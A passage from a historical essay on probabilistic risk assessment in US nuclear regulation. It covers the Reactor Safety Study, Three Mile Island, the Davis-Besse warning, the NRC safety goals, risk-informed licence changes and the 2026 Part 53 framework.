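| Failure of the valves between the reactor and a low-pressure cooling system | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Loss of outside electricity | 0.2 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |

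The study estimated that the smallest breaks would cause about seven times as many meltdowns as the large pipe break on which the AEC had based its emergency cooling rule. Small breaks were ten times as frequent, and the high-pressure pumps needed for them were not much more reliable than the low-pressure pumps for large breaks. Human error mattered after a break of any size, because operators had to realign the emergency cooling system once it had injected its stored water. At Peach Bottom, pipe breaks added little to the risk. Most of the risk came from shutdowns after which the plant could not remove its decay heat, at about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and from failures to shut down, at about 10⁻⁵ per year. The second figure is 100 times the limit that the AEC's staff had informally set for any one scenario.

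The calculation for a loss of outside electricity shows how much a shared part could matter. Surry lost outside power about once in five years. The backup system that supplied water to the steam generators then had a 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ chance of failing, and there was a one-in-five chance that the grid would not come back within about an hour. Multiplying these gives 0.2 × 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.2, or 6 × 10⁻⁶ per year. With outside power available, the backup water system would have failed only about a quarter as often. Much of the difference came from an emergency diesel generator that Surry's two reactors shared, which would serve only one of them in a power cut.

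The valve failure in the fourth row caused few meltdowns but most of the large releases from Surry. Two one-way valves in series kept reactor water, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, out of a cooling system built for 600. If both failed, the cooling system would almost certainly burst, draining the reactor, disabling part of its emergency cooling and letting radioactivity out through a building outside the containment. One fault would therefore defeat several layers of protection. The plant had no way to detect that one valve had already failed. The team calculated that testing the valves every month would make the accident about 20 times less likely. This is a strong argument for the method, because a cheap test could remove most of a serious risk that the fixed list of accidents had not revealed.

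### The executive summary

Rasmussen's team found that meltdowns were more likely than most experts had thought, but most would do little harm outside the plant. Only about one in 170 would kill more than ten people within a year. The worst accident the team calculated would kill 3,300 people within a year, with a probability of one in a billion per reactor per year.

The executive summary used these results in charts comparing 100 reactors with other dangers. It said that fires, explosions, air crashes and similar events were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people, and that a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed 1,000 people in an American city. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC, had already told Congress that the chance of a major accident was like that of drawing four of a kind in poker twice.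 Bartel reports that critics objected to comparing very uncertain estimates with the well-known odds of card games and air crashes.

An advantage of 10,000 to one could remain even if the probabilities were far off. The bigger problem is that the charts counted only deaths soon after the accident. In a separate table, the summary estimated that an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor per year would cause 170 cancers a year for a few decades, or about 5,000 over 30 years. At that probability, the charts would show fewer than ten deaths. A footnote disclosed the omission and explained that the team had no comparable data on delayed deaths from other kinds of accident. That is a fair reason to leave delayed deaths off the charts, but it also means the charts could not support a general claim about which danger was greater.

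### The Lewis review

In 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that held hearings on the study, told the NRC that many people believed the report made its conclusions look more certain and comprehensive than they were. He asked for a new summary. The NRC instead appointed a panel of seven experts, chaired by Hal Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to review the whole study. The panel reported in September 1978.

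The reviewers strongly endorsed the method. In Bartel's account, they credited the study with making reactor safety more rational, mapping many accident sequences, and showing how to calculate the risk of a sequence when data exist. They also thought regulators paid too little attention to transients, small breaks and human error. Their main complaints were that the study overstated its conclusions and their certainty. Budnitz, one of the seven reviewers, recalled that the executive summary greatly overstated what anyone could conclude from a study of two reactors, and that the team had underestimated its uncertainties "by a good deal".

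The summary's charts put the uncertainty in the probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. The team's random sampling accounted for uncertainty in individual failure rates, but some errors affect many rates at once. If pumps fail more often in reactors than in chemical plants, for example, the estimated probability of every accident sequence involving a pump failure is too low, and the errors do not cancel out. Sampling also cannot account for sequences the team left out.

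The reviewers had doubts about the weather model and thought the evacuation assumptions were too optimistic. They found the treatment of earthquakes, fires and human error inadequate. They also objected that the study considered only accidents that begin with the reactor at full power.

The earthquake estimate shows how rough some of this work was. The team used a published estimate that an earthquake of the size a plant was designed for had a 10⁻³ probability of disabling any one safety system. A meltdown generally required two systems to fail, which had a probability of 10⁻⁶ if they were independent and 10⁻³ if they always failed together. With no better information, the team chose a value halfway between the two in powers of ten, about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and concluded that earthquakes cause a meltdown about once in 10 million reactor-years. The guess about dependence had a limited effect, since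 assuming that the systems always fail together raised the result only about fivefold at sites on firm ground. A more serious weakness was that the estimate relied on general figures for earthquakes and equipment, so it could miss a badly anchored tank or cabinet at a particular plant.

The team at first relied on a judgment that a serious fire was unlikely. Then, in March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. The team worked out how close that fire had come to melting the core and estimated that fires would cause about 10⁻⁵ meltdowns per reactor per year, a fifth as many as all other causes combined. It decided that this addition fell within its existing range of uncertainty, but acknowledged that one fire might not be typical.

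In January 1979, the NRC's commissioners responded to the review by withdrawing their endorsement of the executive summary, calling the study's peer review inadequate, and warning against uncritical use of its absolute risk figures. They also said the study contained important insights, so the withdrawal was only partial. Newspapers mostly missed the distinction, and *The New York Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study".

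### What later studies fixed

Saul Levine, who had run the study day to day and now headed the NRC's research office, began work on the gaps. Most of the new projects started two months later, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed a method for estimating earthquake risk, and Sandia National Laboratories studied fires and human error. Analysts later extended PRA to floods outside the plant and to reactors not running at full power. They could then calculate these risks for a particular plant, whereas Rasmussen's team had often relied on rough bounds or general judgment.

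Other studies addressed the objection that two reactors cannot represent an industry. A German team applied similar techniques to the Biblis plant and got similar results. In 1990 the NRC published a study of five American plants, using more than 15 years of new research and operating data. Its results were also similar, though it found the plants somewhat safer than Rasmussen's team had estimated. Human error has been harder to deal with, and Bartel's 2016 history still lists models of it as work in progress.

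No later study could show that its list of accidents was complete. Rasmussen's team had admitted that it could not prove this, though it thought its systematic search made a major omission unlikely. Budnitz said in 2015 that the Reactor Safety Study had missed no important sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". He knows the field well, but he was judging a familiar type of reactor after 40 more years of operation. The team also left sabotage out of its calculations because it found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would attempt it.

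## Three Mile Island, 1979: a test of both methods

On 28 March 1979, about two months after the NRC withdrew its support for the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study, the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partly melted. The accident began with ordinary faults and a leak far smaller than the pipe break that regulators had concentrated on. President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission to investigate, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) put less blame on the equipment than on the people and organisations that designed, ran and regulated the plant.

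### How the core lost its water

Unit 2 was a pressurized-water reactor, in which pumps push water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. That water boils a separate loop of water in tanks called steam generators, and the steam drives the turbine. At 4 a.m. the pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped. The reactor's own water could no longer shed its heat, so its pressure rose and a relief valve opened to let some of it out. Within about eight seconds, the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction.

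Backup pumps started, but closed valves kept their water out of the steam generators for the first eight minutes. Bartel blames the closed valves on an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Meanwhile, the relief valve should have closed again when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and water escaped from the reactor for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

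About two minutes into the accident, the emergency pumps started automatically and began injecting 1,000 gallons of water a minute. According to the Kemeny Commission, the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system that holds a cushion of steam above its water. Normally, plenty of water in the pressurizer means plenty of water in the reactor. But the open relief valve was at the top of this tank. As pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The gauge reading therefore rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, because without the steam cushion they would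 lose control of the pressure. Within about five minutes of the start, they began to cut the emergency flow, eventually to less than 100 gallons a minute.

Other instruments could have shown the operators their mistake, but more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to silence the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The alarm printer ran more than an hour behind and jammed at one point.

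Soon after 5 a.m., steam in the system began to shake the main coolant pumps. The operators shut down two pumps at about 5:14 and the other two at about 5:41, which stopped the strong flow through the core. The water level then fell below the top of the fuel. At 6:22 an operator stopped the leak by closing the block valve, a second valve on the same line as the relief valve. But nobody yet understood how little water remained, and the emergency pumps ran too slowly or not at all for long periods that day.

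Before anyone could open the reactor, the Kemeny Commission estimated that about 90% of the fuel rods had failed and that temperatures may have exceeded 4,000°F (about 2,200°C) in the top third of the core. It also estimated that steam had reacted with between 44% and 63% of the zirconium, compared with the 1% allowed by the emergency cooling rule. Inspections years later showed that about half the core had melted.

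### What the containment kept in

The reaction between zirconium and steam produced at least 1,000 pounds of hydrogen, much of which escaped through the open valve into the containment. Shortly before 2 p.m. the hydrogen there burned and raised the pressure in the building by 28 pounds per square inch, which the containment withstood.

Nobody had designed the containment for a hydrogen fire. During licensing, the utility had said that hydrogen would not reach a significant concentration until weeks after a large pipe break, and the NRC had agreed. At Three Mile Island it took less than ten hours. The containment survived because its designers had made it strong enough to hold the steam from a large pipe break, which also made it strong enough to withstand the fire. This is good evidence that the AEC was right in 1966 not to relax its containment requirements in exchange for better emergency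 cooling.

Very little of the most worrying radioactive material escaped. The plant released 13 to 17 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine, roughly one part in 1.5 million of the total. About 22 million curies stayed in the cooling system, the containment and the tanks of a neighbouring auxiliary building. The Kemeny Commission found no detectable release of long-lived caesium or strontium. But 2.4 million to 13 million curies of noble gases escaped, because these gases barely react and are hard to trap. Bartel writes that the accident did not cause a significant dose to the public.

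The containment was not the only thing that limited the release, though. About 4 million of those 22 million curies of iodine ended up outside it, in the auxiliary building's tanks. Contaminated water had reached them through a system that draws off reactor water and returns it, and most of the escaping gas followed the same route. The containment also did not seal for several hours, because the only trigger was a pressure above 4 pounds per square inch inside the building. Licensing guidance from 1975 called for more than one kind of trigger, but the NRC had not applied it to plants with older construction permits. The delay made little difference to the release. Much of the iodine stayed in the plant because it had dissolved in water. Inside the containment, the water held about 300 times as much iodine as the air.

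The reactor was a total loss and never ran again. The Kemeny Commission had put the cost of the accident at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the reactor, and more if not.

### What the licensing analysis left out

The equipment designed for a large pipe break mostly worked. The failure was in the analysts' assumptions about everything else, in which the Kemeny Commission found several gaps.

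The most basic one came from the single-failure criterion, which did not require licence applicants to analyse two independent failures. At Three Mile Island, the plant lost its normal feedwater, then its backup feedwater, and then the relief valve stuck open. The operators then cut the emergency flow. None of these faults was unusual, and the licensing analysis covered some of them one at a time.

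The relief valve also escaped scrutiny because it was not classed as "safety-related", the category on which the NRC concentrated its reviews. The utility proposed the classification and the NRC approved it, without precise criteria. Items outside the class did not have to meet the NRC's design criteria, have a backup or be testable, and they usually were not inspected. The relief valve was left out because the block valve could shut off the line if the relief valve stuck, and the block valve was left out because the relief valve was in front of it. As a result, nobody had to show that the pair would work.

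The block valve worked when an operator finally closed it. The plant had a backup for the stuck relief valve, but operators had no reliable way to learn that they needed it. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that the plant would lose coolant until someone closed the block valve.

The commission traced this to a wider habit of focusing on the worst possible equipment failure. Designers studied the large pipe break thoroughly, then assumed they had little reason to worry about lesser accidents. But a large break develops so fast that automatic equipment has to handle it, while a small one may unfold over hours, and its outcome may depend on what people do. The plant's protection against the small leak therefore relied on its operators, whom the design-basis analysis largely ignored.

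Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's systems safety division, told the commission that regulators had thought of the operator as "a force for good", so leaving operators out of the calculation seemed pessimistic. It is pessimistic only if operators can do nothing worse than fail to help. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps would have kept running without the operators, so including them would have made the calculation more pessimistic.

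The NRC's enforcement office judged the operators more harshly, concluding that there would have been no accident if they had followed their procedures for a loss of coolant. The Kemeny Commission accepted that the accident would have been minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on. But it replied that they did not know for more than two hours that they were losing coolant, so they had no reason to open those procedures, which were in any case inconsistent and misleading. The commission's argument is stronger, because the procedures could help only after the operators had diagnosed the loss of coolant.

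The line between design-basis and beyond-design-basis accidents also affected what operators could see. In 1975 the NRC considered requiring more instruments for diagnosing accidents. The Atomic Industrial Forum opposed this, partly because the instruments would cover accidents beyond the design basis, and the requirement was delayed. During the accident, the control room could not display the full range of temperatures from the sensors in the core, which added to the confusion. In 1976 the advisory committee the NRC had inherited from the AEC asked for more study of possible accidents at Unit 2, including improbable ones, before the plant began commercial operation. The staff labelled this a "generic" issue, one that applied to many plants, which allowed the NRC to license the plant in 1978 without resolving it.

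### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months before the accident, much the same thing had happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open, the pressure fell, and the level in the pressurizer rose. The operators interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because they trusted the rising level. Someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor suffered no serious damage. It had been running at only 9% of full power, so its fuel produced roughly a tenth of the decay heat that Unit 2 had to remove.

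Several people understood the danger. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote an internal memo urging the company to give operators clear instructions. The engineer warned that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, analysed the combination of a rising level and falling pressure, and his analysis went to Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and its advisory committee. None of this led to a warning to the utilities.

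The Kemeny Commission found out how the lesson of the Davis-Besse event was lost. The NRC published a description of the event that left out the operators' interference and filed it under valve malfunctions rather than operator errors. Utilities had to report significant incidents, but the NRC had no systematic way of reviewing the reports. One inspector spent about five months in 1978 trying to get his office to act on the operators' mistake, and then went directly to two of the NRC's commissioners. They took him seriously, but they met him only a week before the accident at Three Mile Island.

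Both methods could have used this information without new theory. A deterministic analyst could have added to the list an accident in which operators turn off the emergency pumps, and a probabilistic analyst could have added a branch to the event tree. To use made-up numbers, suppose a plant has a small leak once in 1,000 years, and its emergency pumps all fail in one leak out of 1,000. The core then melts about once in a million years. If operators also misread the gauge and turn off working pumps in one leak out of ten, the core melts about once in 10,000 years, a hundred times as often, and more reliable pumps would barely lower that rate.

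### Did the Reactor Safety Study predict it?

The Kemeny Commission gave the Rasmussen study substantial credit for analysing the kinds of events, equipment failures and human errors that occurred in the accident, and for showing that small breaks were much more likely than the large design-basis break and could have the same consequences. It added that American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years, and that by the study's figures an accident like Three Mile Island "should have been expected during that period".

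The study's headline figure doesn't support that claim if the accident in question is a meltdown. The study put core melts at one per 20,000 reactor-years. If accidents arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in *N* reactor-years is:

1 − e^(−N/20,000)

For *N* = 400 this is about 2%. The study made no allowance for partial melts, so it is fair to count the one at Three Mile Island as a core melt. The result depends heavily on the frequency:

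| Assumed frequency per reactor-year | What it corresponds to | Chance of at least one event in 400 reactor-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | The study's core-melt estimate | 2% |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | Five times that estimate | 10% |
| 10⁻³ | The study's estimate for the smallest breaks at Surry, most of which would not melt the core | 33% |
| 2.5 × 10⁻³ | One event in 400 reactor-years | 63% |

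The commission's claim fits the leak better than the meltdown. A small leak somewhere in the country by 1979 would not have surprised anyone who had read the study, but a melted core should have surprised them a lot.

One accident cannot establish the true frequency of meltdowns. A fivefold error was within the range that the study's executive summary gave for its probabilities, and the Lewis review had already concluded that the real uncertainty was larger. But the accident is still evidence, because an analyst who had thought frequencies of one in 1,000 and one in 20,000 per reactor-year equally plausible should have judged the higher one about 14 times as likely as the lower after a single meltdown in 400 reactor-years.

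The study can also be excused because it had not examined this kind of plant. Its pressurized-water reactor, Surry, was a Westinghouse design, while Three Mile Island's was by Babcock & Wilcox. Bartel says the accident sequences at the two plants cannot be directly compared because their steam generators differ. Those at Three Mile Island held less water, so they boiled dry sooner after losing their supply and left the operators less time. A study of Babcock & Wilcox plants might well have paid more attention to the relief valve.

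It might still have missed the operators' mistake. Bartel notes that the Surry analysis did not include a sequence in which operators misread an instrument and so turned off pumps they needed. The human errors in Rasmussen's fault trees were largely slips in testing and maintenance, or failures to carry out a required step. At Three Mile Island, the operators deliberately did what their training had taught them was right. An analyst can use records of similar tasks to estimate how often people forget to reopen a valve, but has to think of a misunderstanding like this one before including it in the analysis.

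Bartel counts the outcome as a further success for the study, which had predicted that the containment would usually hold in a severe accident. The study estimated that only one meltdown in about 170 would kill more than ten people within a year. A single mild outcome is consistent with that estimate, but it would also be consistent with one in ten, so it is weak evidence of how rare meltdowns that deadly are.

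Historians of the NRC have nonetheless tended to tell the story as a vindication. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), an NRC blog post about the Rasmussen report, says the accident "destroyed a reactor, but it saved a report". According to the post, the commissioners' rejection of the executive summary had discouraged the staff from using PRA. Tom Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, said it had "a chilling effect". After the accident, official inquiries called for more risk assessment. One was the NRC's own special inquiry, led by the Washington lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, which recommended in January 1980 that quantitative risk analysis play a larger part in design reviews.

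Wellock also credits the study with "prophetically identifying" weaknesses that led to the accident. But he warns that because the study turned out well, histories of PRA make its success look inevitable. The method was untried when the AEC launched the study in 1972, and he thinks the project almost ended in a fiasco.

The strongest argument that the accident vindicated the study concerns its priorities. The study concluded that small leaks and human error deserved more attention than the large pipe break, and the accident involved both. The estimated gap between small and large breaks was wide enough that this advice did not depend on the exact numbers. The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC had made no systematic use of the study in reviewing designs, so regulators had not really tried to act on it. The study's predictions are more open to the objection that they look good only in hindsight.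 The team analysed many sequences, and readers remember the family that resembles the accident. The team had also left out the step that turned a leak into a meltdown.

### Counting near misses

The Lewis review had advised the NRC to apply the kind of analysis used in the Reactor Safety Study to events that had happened at plants, partly because of doubt about whether the study's list of accident sequences was complete. The NRC began doing so in 1979 with its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, as Coyne (2024), of the NRC's research office, describes in *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities*.

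A precursor is an event that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. The analyst treats the failures that occurred as certain in the plant's event trees, then calculates how likely core damage was. For example, if a stuck valve leaves the core depending on pumps that fail once in 1,000 demands, the event scores 10⁻³. If equipment was faulty but no accident required it, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if it scores at least 10⁻⁶. The NRC calls precursors that score at least 10⁻⁴ "important" and reports those that score at least 10⁻³ to Congress.

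This makes better use of a short record than counting meltdowns does. Suppose a fleet has no meltdowns in 400 reactor-years but ten events that each had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to one. The meltdown count alone gives only an upper limit on the rate. Adding the ten probabilities gives 0.1 expected meltdowns in 400 reactor-years, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The sum is rough, because it depends on the analysts' probabilities and can count the same risk twice if they treat related failures separately.

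The scores also depend on what the analyst includes in the tree. Davis-Besse would have scored high in an analysis that included the operators' decision to interfere with the pumps. The NRC's published account left that decision out, so an analyst working from it would have scored a stuck valve with working emergency cooling.

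## Safety goals and risk-informed licensing in the United States, 1986 to 2026

The precursor programme applied probabilities to past events. In the 1980s the NRC also began to use probabilities to decide which equipment reactor owners must install, and to say how much risk a reactor may add to the lives of people nearby.

### Two rules for accidents off the list

The dispute over reactors that fail to shut down began in 1969 and ended in 1984 with a rule requiring owners to have equipment in case the shutdown system fails. This equipment must be separate from that system and work differently. In a pressurized-water reactor, it must start the backup water supply to the steam generators and stop the turbine, so that the plant keeps removing heat while operators find another way to stop the chain reaction. In a boiling-water reactor, it must stop the pumps that drive water through the core,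 which lowers power, and be able to inject boron, which absorbs neutrons.

In 1988 the NRC added a rule on station blackout, in which a plant loses outside electricity and its emergency diesel generators fail too. The single-failure criterion covers the loss of one generator but not of all of them. The blackout rule requires each plant to be able to keep its core cool for a set time without either source of power. The time depends on how often the plant is likely to lose outside power, how quickly that power would be restored, and the number and reliability of its generators. The NRC added further requirements after the 2011 tsunami in Japan.

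These rules are deterministic in form, because an owner either meets them or does not. Probability influenced the earlier decision to write them. The two accidents they address each require several failures at once, which the licensing analysis ignored, and the Reactor Safety Study had given reasons to worry about both.

### The safety goals

The NRC first addressed how safe a whole plant should be in a March 1983 policy statement on safety goals, which it presented as a response to Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission. *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006), a history by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, says the commissioners considered existing rules sufficient to protect the public. They also warned against drawing firm conclusions from the PRAs then available, because analysts had not done them consistently and the uncertainties were large.

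The NRC issued the lasting version of its safety goals on 4 August 1986. The goals rest on the principle that nuclear power should not add significantly to the other risks people face, according to the NRC's replies to comments on a later rule (NRC, 2026). Two quantitative health objectives express this principle, one for early death, which follows soon after a large dose of radiation, and one for death from cancer years later. A commenter on the later rule gave the figures for an individual as 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year (one in 2 million) for early death and 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year (one in 500,000) for fatal cancer. The goals do not cover sabotage.

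Nobody can observe a risk of one in 2 million a year, so analysts work back to something that a PRA can estimate. If only accidents that damage the core can kill people outside the plant, then:

individual risk = core damage frequency × chance that such an accident kills that person

The highest chance of death that still meets the objectives therefore depends on how often the core is damaged:

| Core damage frequency per year | Highest chance of early death per accident | Highest chance of fatal cancer per accident |
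| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 80 | 1 in 20 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 |

A plant with a strong containment and good evacuation plans might comfortably meet the objectives even in the top row, while one with a weak containment might fail them even in the bottom row. Analysts therefore also estimate a large early release frequency, which counts only accidents that release a lot of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate. The NRC treats both frequencies as surrogates for the health objectives.

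Analysts classify PRAs by how much of this chain they cover. A level-one PRA stops at core damage, a level-two PRA continues to the release of radioactivity, and a level-three PRA estimates the harm to people and property. According to the Inspector General's history, regulators use level one most often. A decision based on a level-one PRA uses an estimate of the first factor in the equation but assumes the second without estimating it.

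The goals are policy, not law. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public, and the NRC has never defined that as a number. In its 1995 policy statement on PRA, the NRC told its staff to use the goals, allowing for uncertainty, when judging whether existing plants need a new general requirement.

### Plant by plant

The NRC also had to find out how existing plants compared with the goals. In August 1985 it issued a policy on severe accidents, which it defined as accidents with substantial core damage, whether or not they do serious harm outside the plant. The NRC concluded that operating plants posed no undue risk and needed no immediate changes. But PRAs had already found weaknesses specific to individual plants, which a study of a typical plant would miss. Some of these needed only a new procedure or a small design change.

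So in November 1988 the NRC asked every owner to search its plant for such weaknesses, in what it called an Individual Plant Examination. It wanted owners to learn which severe accidents were most likely at their plant and how likely they were, and to make changes where the likelihood was too high. It strongly encouraged PRA but accepted other methods. The NRC later added fires, earthquakes and other external hazards to the request.

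The quality of these studies remained a concern. A 1984 NRC review of PRA, as summarised by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, found that analysts were good at modelling accidents that start inside the plant but less advanced on earthquakes, fires and floods. Even for internal accidents, estimates of how often the core would melt were generally uncertain by a factor of ten, not counting uncertainty about the models themselves. For external hazards, the true value might be 10 to 30 times higher or lower. In 1991 the NRC's reactor safety advisers wrote to its chairman that PRA was useful but that they had concerns about its quality.

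These limits help explain why the 1995 policy had PRA complement the deterministic rules rather than replace them. Besides ranking accidents by importance, PRA could account for equipment that the licensing analysis had to ignore, such as a fire pump that operators could connect to the reactor in an emergency.

The policy also called for PRAs to be as realistic as practicable, with supporting data open to the public where appropriate. The emergency cooling rule, by contrast, used deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Such assumptions are useful for judging whether a plant would survive an accident, but they distort a ranking of risks. If an analyst doubles the failure rate of pumps to be safe but uses realistic rates for valves, the owner may spend money on pumps when valves are the bigger problem.

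### Changing an existing plant

The policy left open how much extra risk an owner could add when changing something the plant's licence depends on, such as how often workers must test a generator. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 describes how an owner can use PRA to support a request for such a change.

Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and the owner wants to test some equipment less often. The PRA estimates that this will add 3 × 10⁻⁶:

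4 × 10⁻⁵ + 3 × 10⁻⁶ = 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year

The plant would go from one core-damaging accident in 25,000 years to one in about 23,300, an increase of 7.5%. For existing reactors, the NRC describes an increase of up to 10⁻⁶ a year as "very small". This increase is three times that limit, so the owner cannot argue from its size alone that the change is negligible.

The owner must still comply with existing rules and maintain defence in depth, whatever the calculated risk. Suppose a proposed change saved money by letting workers switch off the containment's cooling for months at a time. The core damage frequency might hardly rise, because the containment matters mostly after the core has melted. But the plant would lose much of one layer of protection, and a reviewer could object to that without disputing the calculation.

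An increase of 7.5% can be meaningful even if the baseline is uncertain by a factor of ten, because many of the errors are the same before and after the change. If the PRA overstates how often pipes break, it does so in both calculations, and the error affects the difference between them only where broken pipes make the tested equipment necessary. The difference is still unreliable if the analyst has misjudged the equipment that changes, or left out something that depends on it.

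Plant owners and the NRC also estimate risk differently. Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2017) compared their estimates for two groups of events. The first came from a 1982 NRC report on precursors from 1969 to 1979, which screened 19,400 event reports and found 52 significant ones. For the ten worst, the industry's estimates averaged 11.8% of the NRC's. The second group was ten serious violations since 2000, for which the industry's estimates averaged 12.7% of the NRC's. The industry's estimate was never higher than the NRC's. Lochbaum concluded that the gap had barely narrowed in decades, and that the NRC should close it or stop using the method.

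Lochbaum's figures suggest more progress than he acknowledges. The first group included Three Mile Island, where both sides put the chance of core damage at 100% because it had happened. Without it, the industry's estimates for the other nine averaged about 2% of the NRC's, so the typical gap shrank from roughly fiftyfold in the first group to eightfold in the second. The second group may also exaggerate the disagreement, because Lochbaum chose violations that the NRC had graded yellow or red, its two most serious grades, and the NRC would not have given them those grades if its own risk estimates had been low.

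Still, an eightfold gap is a serious problem for a method that depends on small numbers. If the owner in the example calculated 3 × 10⁻⁶ and the NRC's estimate were eight times as high, it would be about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, more than half the plant's baseline. The outcome could depend on whose model the decision used. Lochbaum quotes a 1975 memo in which Hanauer, the AEC adviser who had called GE's figures fake, wrote that "probabilistic numbers 'prove' nothing".

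### Davis-Besse, 2002

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, was a harder test of this reasoning. Water in a pressurized-water reactor contains boric acid, which can corrode ordinary steel if it leaks out. In 2002 it emerged that risk reasoning had supported postponing an inspection there while acid was eating through the lid of the reactor vessel.

In a PRA, postponing an inspection nearly always appears to add little risk, because the increase lasts only as long as the delay. To use made-up numbers, suppose an analyst believes that small cracks in a reactor's lid add 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year to its core damage frequency. Seven weeks of delay then add about 7 × 10⁻⁶ to the chance of a core-damaging accident, which may seem a risk worth taking to avoid an early shutdown.

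But the calculation uses only what the analyst believes before the inspection, which the inspection is meant to check. Suppose there is also one chance in 100 that unnoticed corrosion has weakened the lid so badly that the core damage frequency is 10⁻² a year. That possibility adds 10⁻⁴ a year to the expected frequency, so the risk of waiting is three times what the analyst calculated.

The deterministic rules were clearer, since a badly corroded lid violates the General Design Criteria whatever the PRA predicts. But both approaches depended on an inspection to find the corrosion.

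### Part 53: an optional new framework

These methods were all developed for reactors cooled by ordinary water. Developers of other types, such as molten salt reactors, had to seek exemptions from rules that did not fit their designs. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 required the NRC to write rules for any reactor technology by the end of 2027.

The NRC published the resulting rule, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), on 30 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April. It is usually called Part 53, after its place in the regulations. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's briefing, stresses that the rule is optional and open to both existing and new technologies. Applicants can still use Part 50, which dates from 1956, or Part 52, which dates from 1989.

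Part 53 shifts the job of listing possible accidents to applicants. They define the risks from their own designs, and the rule does not prescribe specific accident scenarios in advance, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, an assessment by a think tank that supports nuclear power.

1. The applicant searches the design for ways it could fail. eCFR's *Analysis requirements*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, requires a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations" or a combination of these, used together with established engineering methods. The search must cover human errors, equipment failures and external hazards.
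2. The applicant selects licensing-basis events, the accidents and upsets that the licence application must address. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing-basis events*, these range from events that the owner should expect to very unlikely ones, and must include suitable combinations of failures, human errors and hazards.
3. The applicant sorts the events by frequency. One method that the NRC accepts treats those more frequent than 10⁻² a year as anticipated, those between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² as design-basis events, and rarer ones as beyond-design-basis events. Applicants may propose other dividing lines.
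4. The applicant chooses at least one design-basis accident and analyses it deterministically, with conservative assumptions. The analysis may count only on safety-related equipment and on human actions that the operating rules cover.

For the earlier made-up plant with two emergency pumps, this method classifies a small leak that occurs 10⁻³ times a year as a design-basis event. The same leak with both pumps disabled, at about 10⁻⁶ a year, is a beyond-design-basis event. The single-failure criterion would have excluded that combination from the old analysis, but Part 53 requires the applicant to consider such sequences and judge whether the plant's response is acceptable.

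Part 53 also uses the risk analysis to help classify equipment. A middle category covers equipment that is not classified as safety-related but still matters to safety, and it could have included the relief valve at Three Mile Island. Owners must update the analysis at least every five years to reflect operating experience and changes in equipment and procedures.

Even so, PRA has not replaced deterministic analysis. The NRC rejected a commenter's proposal to drop the distinction between the two and use PRA for every event. It kept what it called a "largely deterministic" category of design-basis accidents, consistent with its older rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which publishes international nuclear safety standards, likewise expects designers to use both.

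Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear*, a republished law firm alert, says that PRA is largely complementary under the older rules but central to Part 53, where it affects safety classification, emergency planning and security. The final rule is more flexible than the alert suggests, because the NRC first proposed to require a PRA from every applicant but added alternatives after comments.

The Breakthrough Institute welcomes this because some new designs lack the data or operating history for a full PRA. The argument is reasonable, since guessed failure rates can make a PRA look more certain than it is. But the alternative methods do not make analysts less likely to overlook an accident in a new design. One commenter, quoting a National Academy of Engineering report, said new accident scenarios would always challenge expectations about advanced reactors. The NRC agreed and replied that the rule already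 requires a systematic search.

### Whether the numbers stayed
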